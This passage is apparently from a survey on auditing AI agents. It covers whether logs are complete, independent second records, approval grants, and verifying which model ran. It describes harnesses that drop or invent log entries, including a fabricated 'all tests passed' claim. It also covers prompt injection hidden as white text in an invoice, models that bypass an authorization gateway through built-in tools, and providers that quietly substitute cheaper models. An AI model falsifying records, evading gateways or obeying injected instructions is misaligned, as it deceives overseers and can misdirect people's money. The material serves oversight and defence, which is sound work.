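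Corollary 1 extends the argument to every world. Suppose that, whatever happened in March, the agent could have made one more forbidden payment without changing any independent record that the rule uses. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". If the claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If the claim is true, consider the world where the agent also makes the forbidden payment and leaves it out of the log. The records are unchanged but the claim is now false, so the lemma applies.

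Corollary 3 shows that, under the same condition, sealing the operator's entries with signatures, hash chains and independently held checkpoints cannot justify "supported", because an omitted payment changes none of them. A stronger hash function or a more trustworthy witness would not change this.

The bank statement distinguishes the two worlds, because it shows a fifth debit in the second. But it covers only payments from that account. If the agent can also use the firm's credit card, it could make a forbidden payment that doesn't appear on the bank statement. The auditor then can't decide whether the claim is true without the card statement as well.

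Refuting a claim takes much less evidence. Proposition 1 concerns policies that require a permission for each action. If the records show one such action, and a complete log of permissions contains none that covers it, then "contradicted" is correct in every world that fits the records. A single 80-euro payment without approval refutes the claim about March even if the month's other payment records are lost. The permission log must be complete because a lost approval would look the same as one the manager never gave. If the action alone breaks the policy, as with a payment to a barred account, one authenticated entry is enough to refute the claim.

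One authenticated violation can refute the claim, but supporting it takes records in which any violation would have shown up. The corollaries give only necessary conditions for that support. For example, a bank statement makes support possible, but the auditor still has to match every debit on it and know that the agent had no other way to pay.

The negative result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the audited party can omit an action without leaving a trace in any record the auditor reads. An operator can design a system where this is false. If the bank's system refused any payment that lacked a receipt from a log outside the firm's control, the 45 euros could not have gone out unrecorded. The assumption that the audited party never invents entries matters less. Dropping it adds possible worlds, which only makes support harder. It does matter for Proposition 1 when the agent's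 own entry is the only evidence that the action took place, but operators have little reason to invent violations of their own policies.

Independence is harder to establish than it appears in the model. In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent sends emails, and the independent records come from other teams in the same firm. That may be enough for the firm's internal auditor, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm has to treat those teams as part of the audited party.

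The proof also covers only sound rules, meaning rules that are never wrong. Zhao doesn't consider audits that accept some risk of error, as financial auditors do when they work with samples. An auditor willing to take that risk might treat a long, orderly log as reasonable evidence if harnesses rarely leave actions out.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence records as "complete by construction". For every decision, the architecture produces a record of who acted, under what authority, on which resources, under which policy and with what outcome. Each record may well have all these fields, but an action that bypasses the decision process leaves no such record. The log therefore covers everything the agent did only if something else blocks every other route.

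### What agent software leaves out

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks, mostly for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the harness itself writes it, and in the one case where the log has a checksum, the harness computes that too. The other thirteen keep no such log.

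A language model read each framework's source code three times and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, giving partial credit on the last where the first had given none. Two people re-judged 33 of the study's other findings and agreed with the model on 26, just short of the 80% threshold that Dai and colleagues had set. Neither person checked the finding reported here, so it depends on the two models' judgments. The finding applies to the frameworks as released. An operator can add a separate recorder, though a chain that the harness computes over its own log would not have met the study's standard.

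Dai and colleagues tested such a chain by making a harness falsify its own record. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, reporting that the agent had rerun the tests and all had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs. As with Fernandez's trials, the design made this outcome almost certain, because a chain hashes whatever it receives. The result is still a concrete case of Corollary 3, and the invented test run shows that a harness can break the assumption that the audited party never records something it did not do.

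Records can also be incomplete when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for fixing software, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or a call with an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model again, without saving the reply or the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, this happened in 19 of 28 runs. The model made 412 tool calls across the 28 runs, and 37 are missing from the saved records. Of these, 21 were in replies with several calls, 14 had an argument the harness doesn't allow, and the other 2 are unexplained.

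SWE-agent did not execute the refused calls, so its records are missing attempts, not completed actions. Attempts can still matter to an auditor. If the invoice agent asked to pay three accounts at once, was refused, and then paid only the legitimate one, the record would not show that it had tried to pay the other two.

How often this happens depends on the model. In the same harness, 4 of 28 records were misleading with Claude Sonnet 5, and 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Across all five harnesses and three models in the study, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Most of the harnesses therefore usually produce a fair record, but someone who has only one record cannot tell from it whether it is misleading.

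### Whether a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers can spot a false record. Each of the five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks twice, for at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs. Three language models read the records, the output of the failing test from before the run, and the final change to the code.

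Given the records, Claude Sonnet 5 identified what had been wrong with the software in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 74%. None of them got above 17% when given only the final code.

They were much worse at judging the records themselves. The team took 115 records and made one change to a copy of each, removing, changing or inventing a message. The team refined its method until Claude Sonnet 5, one of the three readers, could no longer reliably pick out the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Clumsier alterations would be easier to catch. The readers saw one copy at a time. Twenty human volunteers did the same task, with three people judging each copy.

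| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Copies with a message removed called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| Human volunteers (majority) | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Only the third column bears on completeness. DeepSeek flagged records with a missing message about as often as untouched ones, so its flags gave almost no information about whether a message was missing. Gemini caught most of the omissions but also wrongly flagged two in five untouched records. Claude did best on balance but still missed about six in ten omissions.

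The falsified aider records gave a similar result. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether each record was a faithful account of the run. Claude said that 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply were unfaithful, but it said the same of 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14, and 11 of 14 honest ones. The invented test run was easier to catch. Claude flagged all 14 records that contained it and DeepSeek flagged 11, probably because there was a claim about tests without any test output. An omission often leaves no such inconsistency in the record.

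The models also overestimated how well their evidence was supported. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and label each quotation as either the agent's words alone or supported by something else. Claude labelled 87% of its quotations as supported, but a mechanical check found support for 69%. Gemini labelled 96% as supported and DeepSeek 94%, but the check found support for 41% and 48% respectively. The check counted tool output that the harness had recorded itself as support. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written. An auditor who asks a model to summarise an agent's log should therefore not rely on the model's assessment of whether the log supports the summary.

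### Comparing the log with a second account

As an alternative, Dai and colleagues tested a second writer, a party outside the harness's control that keeps its own account of the same events. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the team placed a recorder at each of these points. One logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged each program the agent started and each file it changed.

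A program then compares this ledger with the harness's record in both directions, as an accountant tests completeness and occurrence. A message found only in the ledger is an omission from the record, while one found only in the record is an invention or a rewrite. The paper calls the search for inventions and rewrites the reverse check. The program needs a short set of rules for each harness's file format and some exemptions for text that a harness may properly write without sending to the model.

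| Records tested | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| First set of runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | not measurable |
| Held-out runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second row is closer to an auditor's situation than the first. Most of its 37 false alarms occur because the last tool output of a run goes into the record but never back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no matching entry. Dai and colleagues had foreseen this for one harness and extended the exemption to two more after reading those harnesses' records. The false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 is therefore too low, since an auditor with only the original exemptions would have wrongly suspected about one honest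 record in three.

The third row is the best evidence in the paper, because the team committed every rule and exemption before the first of those runs. The program found 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. It raised no false alarms, since the omissions it reported in 15 of the 84 unaltered records were real tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped. Lax rules don't explain this result, because the program flagged all 199 unaltered records that the team compared with the ledger of a different task.

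Those 84 runs used three of the five harnesses. The team later ran the other two under the same rules. The program found 52 of 56 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of 56 unaltered records. The 52 include five omissions added in a later correction. The scoring script, set in advance, could not read one harness's database export properly and counted only 3 of 8 omissions there as found. After the team decoded the export, the count was 8 of 8.

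Dai and colleagues also had a model try to add false entries that would escape the comparison. The original rules caught 65 of 100 attempts. The repaired rules caught all 50 attempts in a second round, though they also raised a few more false alarms on one harness. Rules for an adversarial setting will probably keep needing repairs like this, so a clean result from any fixed version is somewhat less reassuring.

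There is no sign that a reader can replace a mechanical comparison. When the models received the ledger along with the record, they named the fault no more often than without it. The team didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, so whether it would help with that is unknown. Overhead is not much of an obstacle. The recorder on the model side added about a millisecond per call, and the stored data came to 2.78 times the size of the harness's records, though the team considers only 1.08 times strictly necessary.

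*Hearsay* is a preprint that covers only five harnesses, fourteen coding tasks of a few minutes each, and one operator, the research team itself. An agent that handles a firm's payments for months, with several tools and occasional failures, would produce messier records and probably more discrepancies with innocent causes. The main comparison also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. If the operator runs it, the ledger guards against a faulty or compromised harness but gives no added assurance to a customer who distrusts the operator.

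### Where a second writer can sit

The ledger in *Hearsay* combines two positions. For the invoice agent there are at least four, and each would show something different about the 45-euro payment.

| Second writer | What it could record | What it could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's request to pay 45 euros | Whether the harness carried it out |
| Gateway that all outgoing requests must pass | The request to the bank, with amount and payee | Payments by another route |
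| Operating system | That a payment program ran, and whether it reported success | What the program sent or received |
| Bank or payee | That the money arrived | Why the agent paid, and payments elsewhere |

The model provider may already keep a copy of the agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. An operator that rewrote the ledger could not have changed those copies. For the two harnesses added later, which receive the model's output as a stream, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other. All the returned copies matched. A customer who wants to rely on these copies should find out beforehand which calls the provider stores and for how long. An operator that runs an open model on its own machines has no outside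 provider.

A provider also receives only what the harness sends to the model. In one experiment, a harness changed the output of a failing test to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same falsehood as the record. The second recorder exposed the change because the operating system had recorded the test program's failure code. It did so on all 11 runs in which the harness hid a failure, and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. The operating system's data showed that the test had failed, but not what the test had printed.

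A recorder in the operating system is also only as independent as whoever controls the machine. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) cites a design by Zhang that records an agent's actions in the operating system, on hardware the agent's owner controls. That suits someone who runs an agent on their own computer, but if a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor controls both the machine and the recorder.

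Gateways have the same difficulty. Several of the products that Figuera surveys sign a receipt for each tool call at a gateway or proxy, but in most of them the operator runs it. Commercial monitoring services such as Langfuse and LangSmith are not second writers either. An outside company may store the data, but the services collect it from inside the agent's own process. Records from a gateway under someone else's control would be good evidence, provided the agent has no way around it. *Hearsay* closed off other routes in its GPT-5.5 runs by confining each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

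The record can instead come from the parties the agent deals with. Figuera proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call writes the receipt. The agent presents a signed authorization token that includes its owner's public encryption key. The service records the kind of action, the time, the outcome and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts this record so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public transparency log. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token. Neither the agent nor its operator has the key needed to forge a receipt, and the agent cannot redirect receipts to somebody else because the token is signed.

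For the invoice agent, the bank would issue the receipts, so the customer or auditor would not have to accept the firm's copy of the bank statement. The supplier could also issue them, though a fraudster who received the 60 euros would be unlikely to. Figuera calls this last problem collusion. The protocol needs at least one of the services the agent calls to be honest. If they all cooperate with the operator, it cannot detect what they invent together.

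An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt, and neither does a call to a service that hasn't adopted the protocol. An owner who finds three receipts therefore can't tell whether the agent made three calls or thirty. An agent that pays with some other credential would also leave no receipt, because the service learns from the token whom to encrypt for. Services also have to choose to issue receipts, and by Figuera's own account none currently has a reason to. Banks are a partial exception among second writers, because they keep statements for their own purposes.

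No combination of these writers can show that an agent took no actions that they all missed. Zhao lists this as impossible to show even when every required record is present. But an operator can limit the routes through which the agent can act. If the invoice agent has credentials for one bank account and no card, and its machine can reach only the model and the bank, then the provider's copies and the bank's statement together cover almost everything it could have done with the firm's money. An auditor checking whether a log is complete should therefore examine the agent's credentials and network access before asking for the log.

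## Who acted, and did a person approve it?

The third entry in the invoice agent's log records a 60-euro payment and the office manager's approval at 09:09. The bank statement can confirm that the money left the account, but neither it nor the harness's signature on the entry can prove who decided to send the money or what the manager agreed to.

### What a signature identifies

Since a signature identifies only a key, an auditor has to know who or what could have used that key at the time.

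The harness normally holds an agent's signing key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards for login and permissions could apply to agents. One of its rules is that the model must never have access to the agent's credentials, because text in the model's input could trick it into disclosing them. The model itself therefore signs nothing. The harness may sign a payment request whether the model produced it, an engineer typed it in as a test or an intruder inserted it. Protected hardware makes the key harder to steal, but a program running on the machine can usually still ask the hardware to sign.

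Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If the agent logs in with the bookkeeper's username, the bank's records show the same name for both. Kasselman and colleagues would give every agent exactly one identifier of its own. The access token, which the agent presents to a service to show what it may do, would then identify the agent in one field and the person it acts for in another. They advise against static API keys, the long-lived passwords that many services issue to programs, because these keys don't identify who is using them.

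Suppose the invoice agent delegates its payments to a second agent at an accounting service. If it passes on its own access token, the bank sees the invoice agent's name on payments the second agent made. Anyone who found the token in the accounting service's logs could also use it to make another payment. The draft recommends exchanging the token for a new one at each handoff. Within one provider's system, the new token can be a transaction token, which contains details such as the amount and stops working if anyone changes them. But the amount comes from the request being processed, so its presence in the token is not evidence that a person approved it.

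To trace the 60 euros back to the office manager, an auditor would need the log of every server that issued or exchanged a token, and some of these servers may belong to other companies. Methods for this are still in development. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of agents to future work, and in September a contributor to an IETF mailing list announced a revised draft on delegation along such chains (IETF, 2026).

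### When the agent has been misled

An auditor may know exactly which agent signed an action but little about whether anyone wanted it. In an attack called prompt injection, a fraudster can hide an instruction in an invoice, for example in white text on a white page, telling the agent that the supplier has a new account number. If the model follows the instruction, the harness signs the payment as usual, and every field in the entry is accurate.

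How often these attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, based on a published study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents that had email, files and a command line. Among the fully evaluated models, the best refused every attack and the worst refused 38%. The most expensive model refused only half. An auditor can't tell from the signature whether the agent was obeying its user or an attacker, so evidence of what the user wanted has to come from the user.

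### From a person's approval to a grant

Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The permissions come from an authorization server, which is separate from the agent. With a grant specific enough for the 60-euro payment, the steps would be these:

1. The harness asks the authorization server for permission to pay 60 euros to the supplier's account.
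2. The office manager signs in to the server, in a browser or through a notification on a phone, and approves the request. The draft recommends a passkey or another login method that a fake website cannot capture.
3. The server records a grant with the manager's account, the agent, the amount, the payee and the time.
4. The harness proves the agent's identity with the agent's own key and receives an access token.
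5. The harness sends the payment request and the token to a gateway, which checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers this amount and this payee.
6. The gateway passes the request to the bank and logs it. The harness writes its own entry.

The server, the gateway and the harness have now each recorded the payment, so an auditor can compare the three records. The harness cannot produce the grant on its own because the manager never signs in through it.

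An access token usually covers more than one payment. A firm that wants each grant to name an amount and a payee has to set this up itself. In September, participants on the IETF mailing list were still discussing how to tie OAuth permissions to the arguments of a tool call.

Many agent programs bypass the server and ask for approval with a button in their own window. The draft states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that the harness must tie them to a grant from the server. The reason is fairly clear in the invoice case, where the harness both draws the button and records the click, so a faulty or malicious harness could record a click that nobody made. The draft also acknowledges that its preferred method for asking the user does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task, which is when these buttons tend to appear.

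The rule now has somewhat more standing because the IETF's working group on the identity of software services has adopted the text by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims (AIMS). Version 00 of AIMS, from September 2026, which Zhao quotes, keeps the sentence about confirmations. AIMS is still only a draft, and it leaves each operator to decide which actions need a person's approval.

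### One claim about emails, five sets of records

Zhao uses an invented teaching example to show what the rule means for an audit. A firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim an auditor can check: every external email with an attachment that the agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient.

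The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery and computes each attachment's hash itself.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The configuration only: the agent may email any address, and an approval step is set up | March claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: the grant, the agent's entry and the delivery agree on recipient and hash | This email complies |
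| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's interface and a delivery, but no grant in a complete server log | This email violates P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and contains three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

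The configuration in state A shows that the agent could write to any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. It does not record what the agent sent.

In state B, a user called alvarez approved the grant at 10:02:11, the agent's entry is timestamped 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 with the attachment specified in the grant. This is about the strongest evidence available for a single email. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

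State C is the case the AIMS rule addresses. The agent sent a document to a press address after someone using alvarez's account clicked a confirmation in the chat interface. Alvarez may well have wanted the email to go out, but P-7 requires a grant and there wasn't one. The verdict depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period in which the server could have issued a grant, since a person can approve one some time before the agent uses it.

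The evidence in state D looks similar, because again no surviving record contains a grant. But the grant could have been in the hour of logs that the firm lost while moving its storage. Zhao's auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure rather than reporting a violation, because a lost record doesn't prove that nobody approved the action.

In state E, the fourth email came from the agent's account and has no matching grant. The agent may have sent it by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The claim covers only the agent's emails, so an email from a person would fall outside it, while one from the agent would contradict it, provided the server's log is complete. The auditor therefore needs to know who sent the email, which would probably have been easy to determine if the gateway had recorded which program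 sent each message.

Zhao also suggests having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. With that check in place, tx-23 would not have gone out.

### Why the agent's record of an approval is not enough

Corollary 2 in Zhao extends the email case to policies that require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. If the independent records do not show such an approval for some action, no sound rule can return "supported". The corollary uses the same model as the proof that omitted actions prevent a "supported" result.

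The proof follows the one for omissions, with a missing approval in place of an unrecorded payment. If the claim is true in one history, it is false in another that differs only in that no person gave that approval. The independent records are the same in both, since they never showed the approval. The agent's log can also be the same, because the audited party may have written in an approval that nobody gave. The rule therefore gives the same result for both histories.

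The invoice agent can end up in this position in two ways. Either only the harness recorded the office manager's click, or the authorization server recorded an approval but left out a value. If the server's entry reads "payment to supplier approved" without an amount, the manager may have agreed to 6 euros and the entry would look the same. AIMS has this weakness because its minimum audit fields omit the arguments.

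To show that a manager approved an action, we need an independent record with all the values, but we also have to assume that the manager was the one using the signed-in account. That assumption is wrong if a colleague used the manager's password or unlocked phone. A passkey helps against fake login pages but does little to stop someone who picks up an unlocked phone.

### Moving the decision off the agent's machine

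Kodathala's aiAuthZ is a gateway that keeps the keys, the policy and the record on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Each user has a secret key, and every message to the agent comes with an HMAC (the keyed hash described earlier) of the user's name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a random number that the gateway accepts only once. By default, the gateway rejects messages with a timestamp more than 300 seconds off. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in its session, so a hidden instruction doesn't gain authority by claiming to come from the owner.

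The gateway then checks the call against a policy that the agent can't read or change. The policy specifies which roles may use each tool and limits recipients, file paths, web addresses and the number of calls. If the call passes, the gateway can supply the password or key that the outside service needs, so the agent's machine doesn't have to store it. The gateway records every decision in a hash chain.

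Kodathala tested his own system and reports the results in a preprint:

| Test | Result with aiAuthZ | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Eight attack scenarios, 15 models | No attack succeeded | Without it, models refused between 38% and 100% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, a public benchmark | Blocked all 7 tool calls that served the attacker, and 1 legitimate first-time payment | 2 attacks succeeded with a defence that marks untrusted text for the model |
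| Nine incidents from the study of live agents | Blocked 9 | 4 with rules on arguments alone, 0 with delegation tokens alone |

Decisions added at most 0.03 milliseconds per call. The first and third results are weaker than they look, because Kodathala drew the attacks from the same incidents that motivated the design and left out two of the eleven cases as beyond its scope. A gateway that enforces fixed rules should block the attacks those rules were written for. The AgentDojo result is better evidence because others built the benchmark, although seven calls is a small sample. The blocked payment also matters in practice, because an invoice agent with a similar policy might refuse every new supplier until somebody updated the rules.

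The paper describes several limits of the gateway. In trials with two agent programs whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An operator therefore has to disable the tools or block their network access. The gateway also can't stop a series of individually permitted calls that are harmful together. An intruder who controls the gateway defeats the whole design. The gateway's hash chain, like any other, needs an outside witness.

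The most important limit for an audit of approvals is that aiAuthZ verifies who sent the last message, but not whether the sender agreed to the action. If the office manager writes "pay this week's invoices" and one of them is forged, the payment goes through under the manager's authority as long as the policy allows it. The log would show a verified user and a permitted call, but not that the manager approved paying 60 euros to that account. A message that named the amount and the payee would come closer to an approval. Even then, if the manager denied sending the message, the HMAC could not prove otherwise, because the gateway holds the same key.

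### What the approver understood

Even if the records are perfect and show that the manager used their own passkey to grant a payment of 60 euros to the right account a minute before it was made, they don't show that the manager read the invoice or would have noticed a forged one. Zhao lists the approver's understanding among the things that records of this kind can't show.

Whether a person approved an action depends partly on what the screen showed them. In the email case, the grant identifies the attachment by its hash, which nobody can recognise, so the server would have to display the file or a description of it. If a hidden instruction has misled the agent that writes the description, the manager may approve "March stationery" and send money to a fraudster. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, offers a partial remedy. It lets the agent include a reference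 to the user's original prompt, which the server can use to show the original request when it asks for approval. The token can also carry the reference for a later audit. To establish what the manager saw, an auditor would also need the server to keep the text it displayed.

Approval can also become routine. Zhao warns that asking for approval of every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes, but offers no measurements. Under EU law, the people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of this bias, and a log of confirmations doesn't show that they do. Zhao suggests having a person approve a limited batch at once, such as four named documents for one recipient. This interrupts the person less often, and each email can still be checked against what they approved. But it also gives them more to read before a single click, so they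 may not read more carefully.

If the authorization server's log records when each request appeared on the screen, an auditor can see that the manager approved two hundred payments in a row, most of them within two seconds. That pattern could raise suspicion, but all two hundred may have been legitimate invoices from familiar suppliers, in which case a quick glance was enough. To find out whether the manager would catch a false invoice, the firm would have to slip one in occasionally among the real ones, with payment blocked, and count how many the manager refuses.

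## Which model produced the output?

The invoice agent's record names the model that requested the 60-euro payment. Typically, the harness requests a model by name from a provider, the company that runs the model, and copies the name in the provider's response into the entry. A seal protects this name against later changes, but the record still relies on the provider to report the model correctly.

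The provider may not be the model's developer. Many firms buy access from resellers, which offer several developers' models through one account. A reseller pays for each request it passes on, so it can earn more by answering some requests with a cheaper model under the advertised model's name.

### What a model's name leaves out

Two providers that sell a model under the same name may run different weights, the numbers set in training that make up most of a language model. Many providers save memory by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their 8-bit versions. On a mathematics test, Llama-3-70B scored about 36% in both versions, but the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20% to 15%.

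Identical weights can also behave differently under different prompts, tools and settings. The invoice agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text, might tell the model to pay only listed suppliers. Without that instruction, the model might pay anyone. If it had no payment tool, it couldn't make payments at all. Sampling settings such as the temperature affect how often the model picks a less likely word. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that honest providers of the same model choose different settings and default system prompts, usually without documenting them.

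Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked four models about their identity, 500 times each. The answers included at most a family name and a developer, and direct questions about size or precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. Even the family name became unreliable when a system prompt identified other models as Meta's LLaMA.

Zhao analyses the claim "The deployed agent is the one we documented". To test it, an auditor needs a run record that identifies the model and the versions of the tool descriptions and of each control, such as the approval step. These must match the versions in force. Model documentation alone may not cover the controls, and a current NIST draft on documentation leaves the documentation of whole systems to future work.

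For the invoice agent, a testable claim would be that weights with a stated hash, run with a stated system prompt, tool list and sampling settings, produced the four tool calls in the log. The hash also covers the precision, because quantizing the weights changes the file. The operator can record the prompt and tools itself, but evidence about the weights has to come from wherever the model runs.

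### Signed weights

The easiest evidence to obtain is a signature on the model file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a method in which the developer hashes every file of a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the developer can sign under an existing account instead of guarding a long-lived key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the hashing and check the signature, which requires reading the files once.

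Checking the signature on a model's files shows that they are the ones the signer published, but not that they are safe. In 2020, intruders slipped malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network software before the company signed it, so the altered update carried a valid signature. A model's signature also doesn't show that anyone used the files. A provider could download the signed weights, verify them and still answer customers with a smaller model.

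### Attestation, step by step

A secure enclave can connect the file to the reply. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a design that goes roughly like this:

1. The enclave starts from a software image, and the hardware measures it by hashing the firmware and the image.
2. The software in the enclave creates a fresh key pair. The hardware signs the measurement and the new public key with a private key that is not supposed to leave the chip.
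3. The user checks this signature with the hardware vendor's public key and compares the measurement with that of software they trust. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild the image to see what the measurement stands for.
4. The provider sends in the weights, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The software hashes them and stops if the hash isn't the expected one.
5. The user sends an encrypted prompt. The enclave returns the reply with a new attestation that covers the hash of the weights, the prompt and the reply.

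The last step, which extends the attestation to the reply, matters most for a record. If the attestation covered only the software and the weights, the provider could keep a genuine enclave running but answer from another machine. The harness can store the attestation beside the 60-euro entry, and an auditor can then check that the tool call in the entry matches the attested reply. The weights can stay secret throughout because the user sees only their hash.

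An enclave's effect on speed and price depends mostly on the hardware. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, enclave mode reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens (words or word fragments) per second, less than 3%. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and got 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The price was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with enclave support to do far better, but note that such an enclave could not yet span several GPUs, which large models need.

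Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware vendor. In 2025, several academic teams published attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacks require physical access to the machine, and some recovered attestation keys, which can be used to sign false attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand attackers with physical access.

This weakens attestation where a customer needs it, because a provider that owns its machines has physical access to them and may have a motive to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues say their design resists physical attackers because the enclave encrypts its memory. That now looks too optimistic for Intel and AMD hardware, which they name as alternatives to Amazon's. An attestation is still good evidence when the provider rents its machines from a data centre it can't enter, as long as the data centre doesn't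 help it cheat. It also exposes honest mistakes, such as loading the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same steps on several vendors' enclaves and letting each party choose which to trust, but then breaking one enclave would be enough to leak the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it then computes a proof that those weights produced the output from the user's prompt. Checking the proof takes little work and reveals nothing about the weights. The user has to trust the mathematics and the proof software. The user also needs other evidence that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

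The obstacle is how long a proof takes to compute. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. Waiting for a proof before every payment would be impractical for a firm, but it might ask for one after a disputed payment, if the provider had kept the prompt and the weights. Proofs also require the computation to be exactly repeatable, which can be hard to achieve.

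### Recomputing the output

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the prompt and compare the outputs, but these often differ even when everyone is honest. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model, prompt and random seed can give different outputs on different GPUs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several providers, with settings that always choose the most likely word, and never got an exact match with the output of their own copy of the model.

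The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that varies with the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together. Occasionally a tiny difference changes which word scores highest, and the model then continues the text from that word.

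Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this variation is mostly predictable. With unmodified software, repeated runs agreed to the last bit when he held these conditions fixed:

- the type of GPU
- the versions of the software
- the quantization format and the routine that handles it
- how the model is split across GPUs
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together

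Different cards of the same type also gave matching results. The results often changed with the number of other requests in a batch, but not with their content. The only randomness came from a routine for certain quantized models, which performs additions in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the results from several types of NVIDIA GPU. Most of those tests covered single parts of a model with 4 billion weights, and one covered a full pass through it, so the method is still unproven for large commercial models.

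These conditions rarely change while a model is running, except for the batch size, so a provider would have to log only that one extra number per step. An auditor could then check random entries and get a clear pass or fail. A provider could instead make the software give the same result under all conditions. Cankaya cites one such attempt that reduced throughput by about 20% and a newer one by the developer DeepSeek with minimal reported overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the system rechecks tokens in a fixed order of addition before releasing them to the user.

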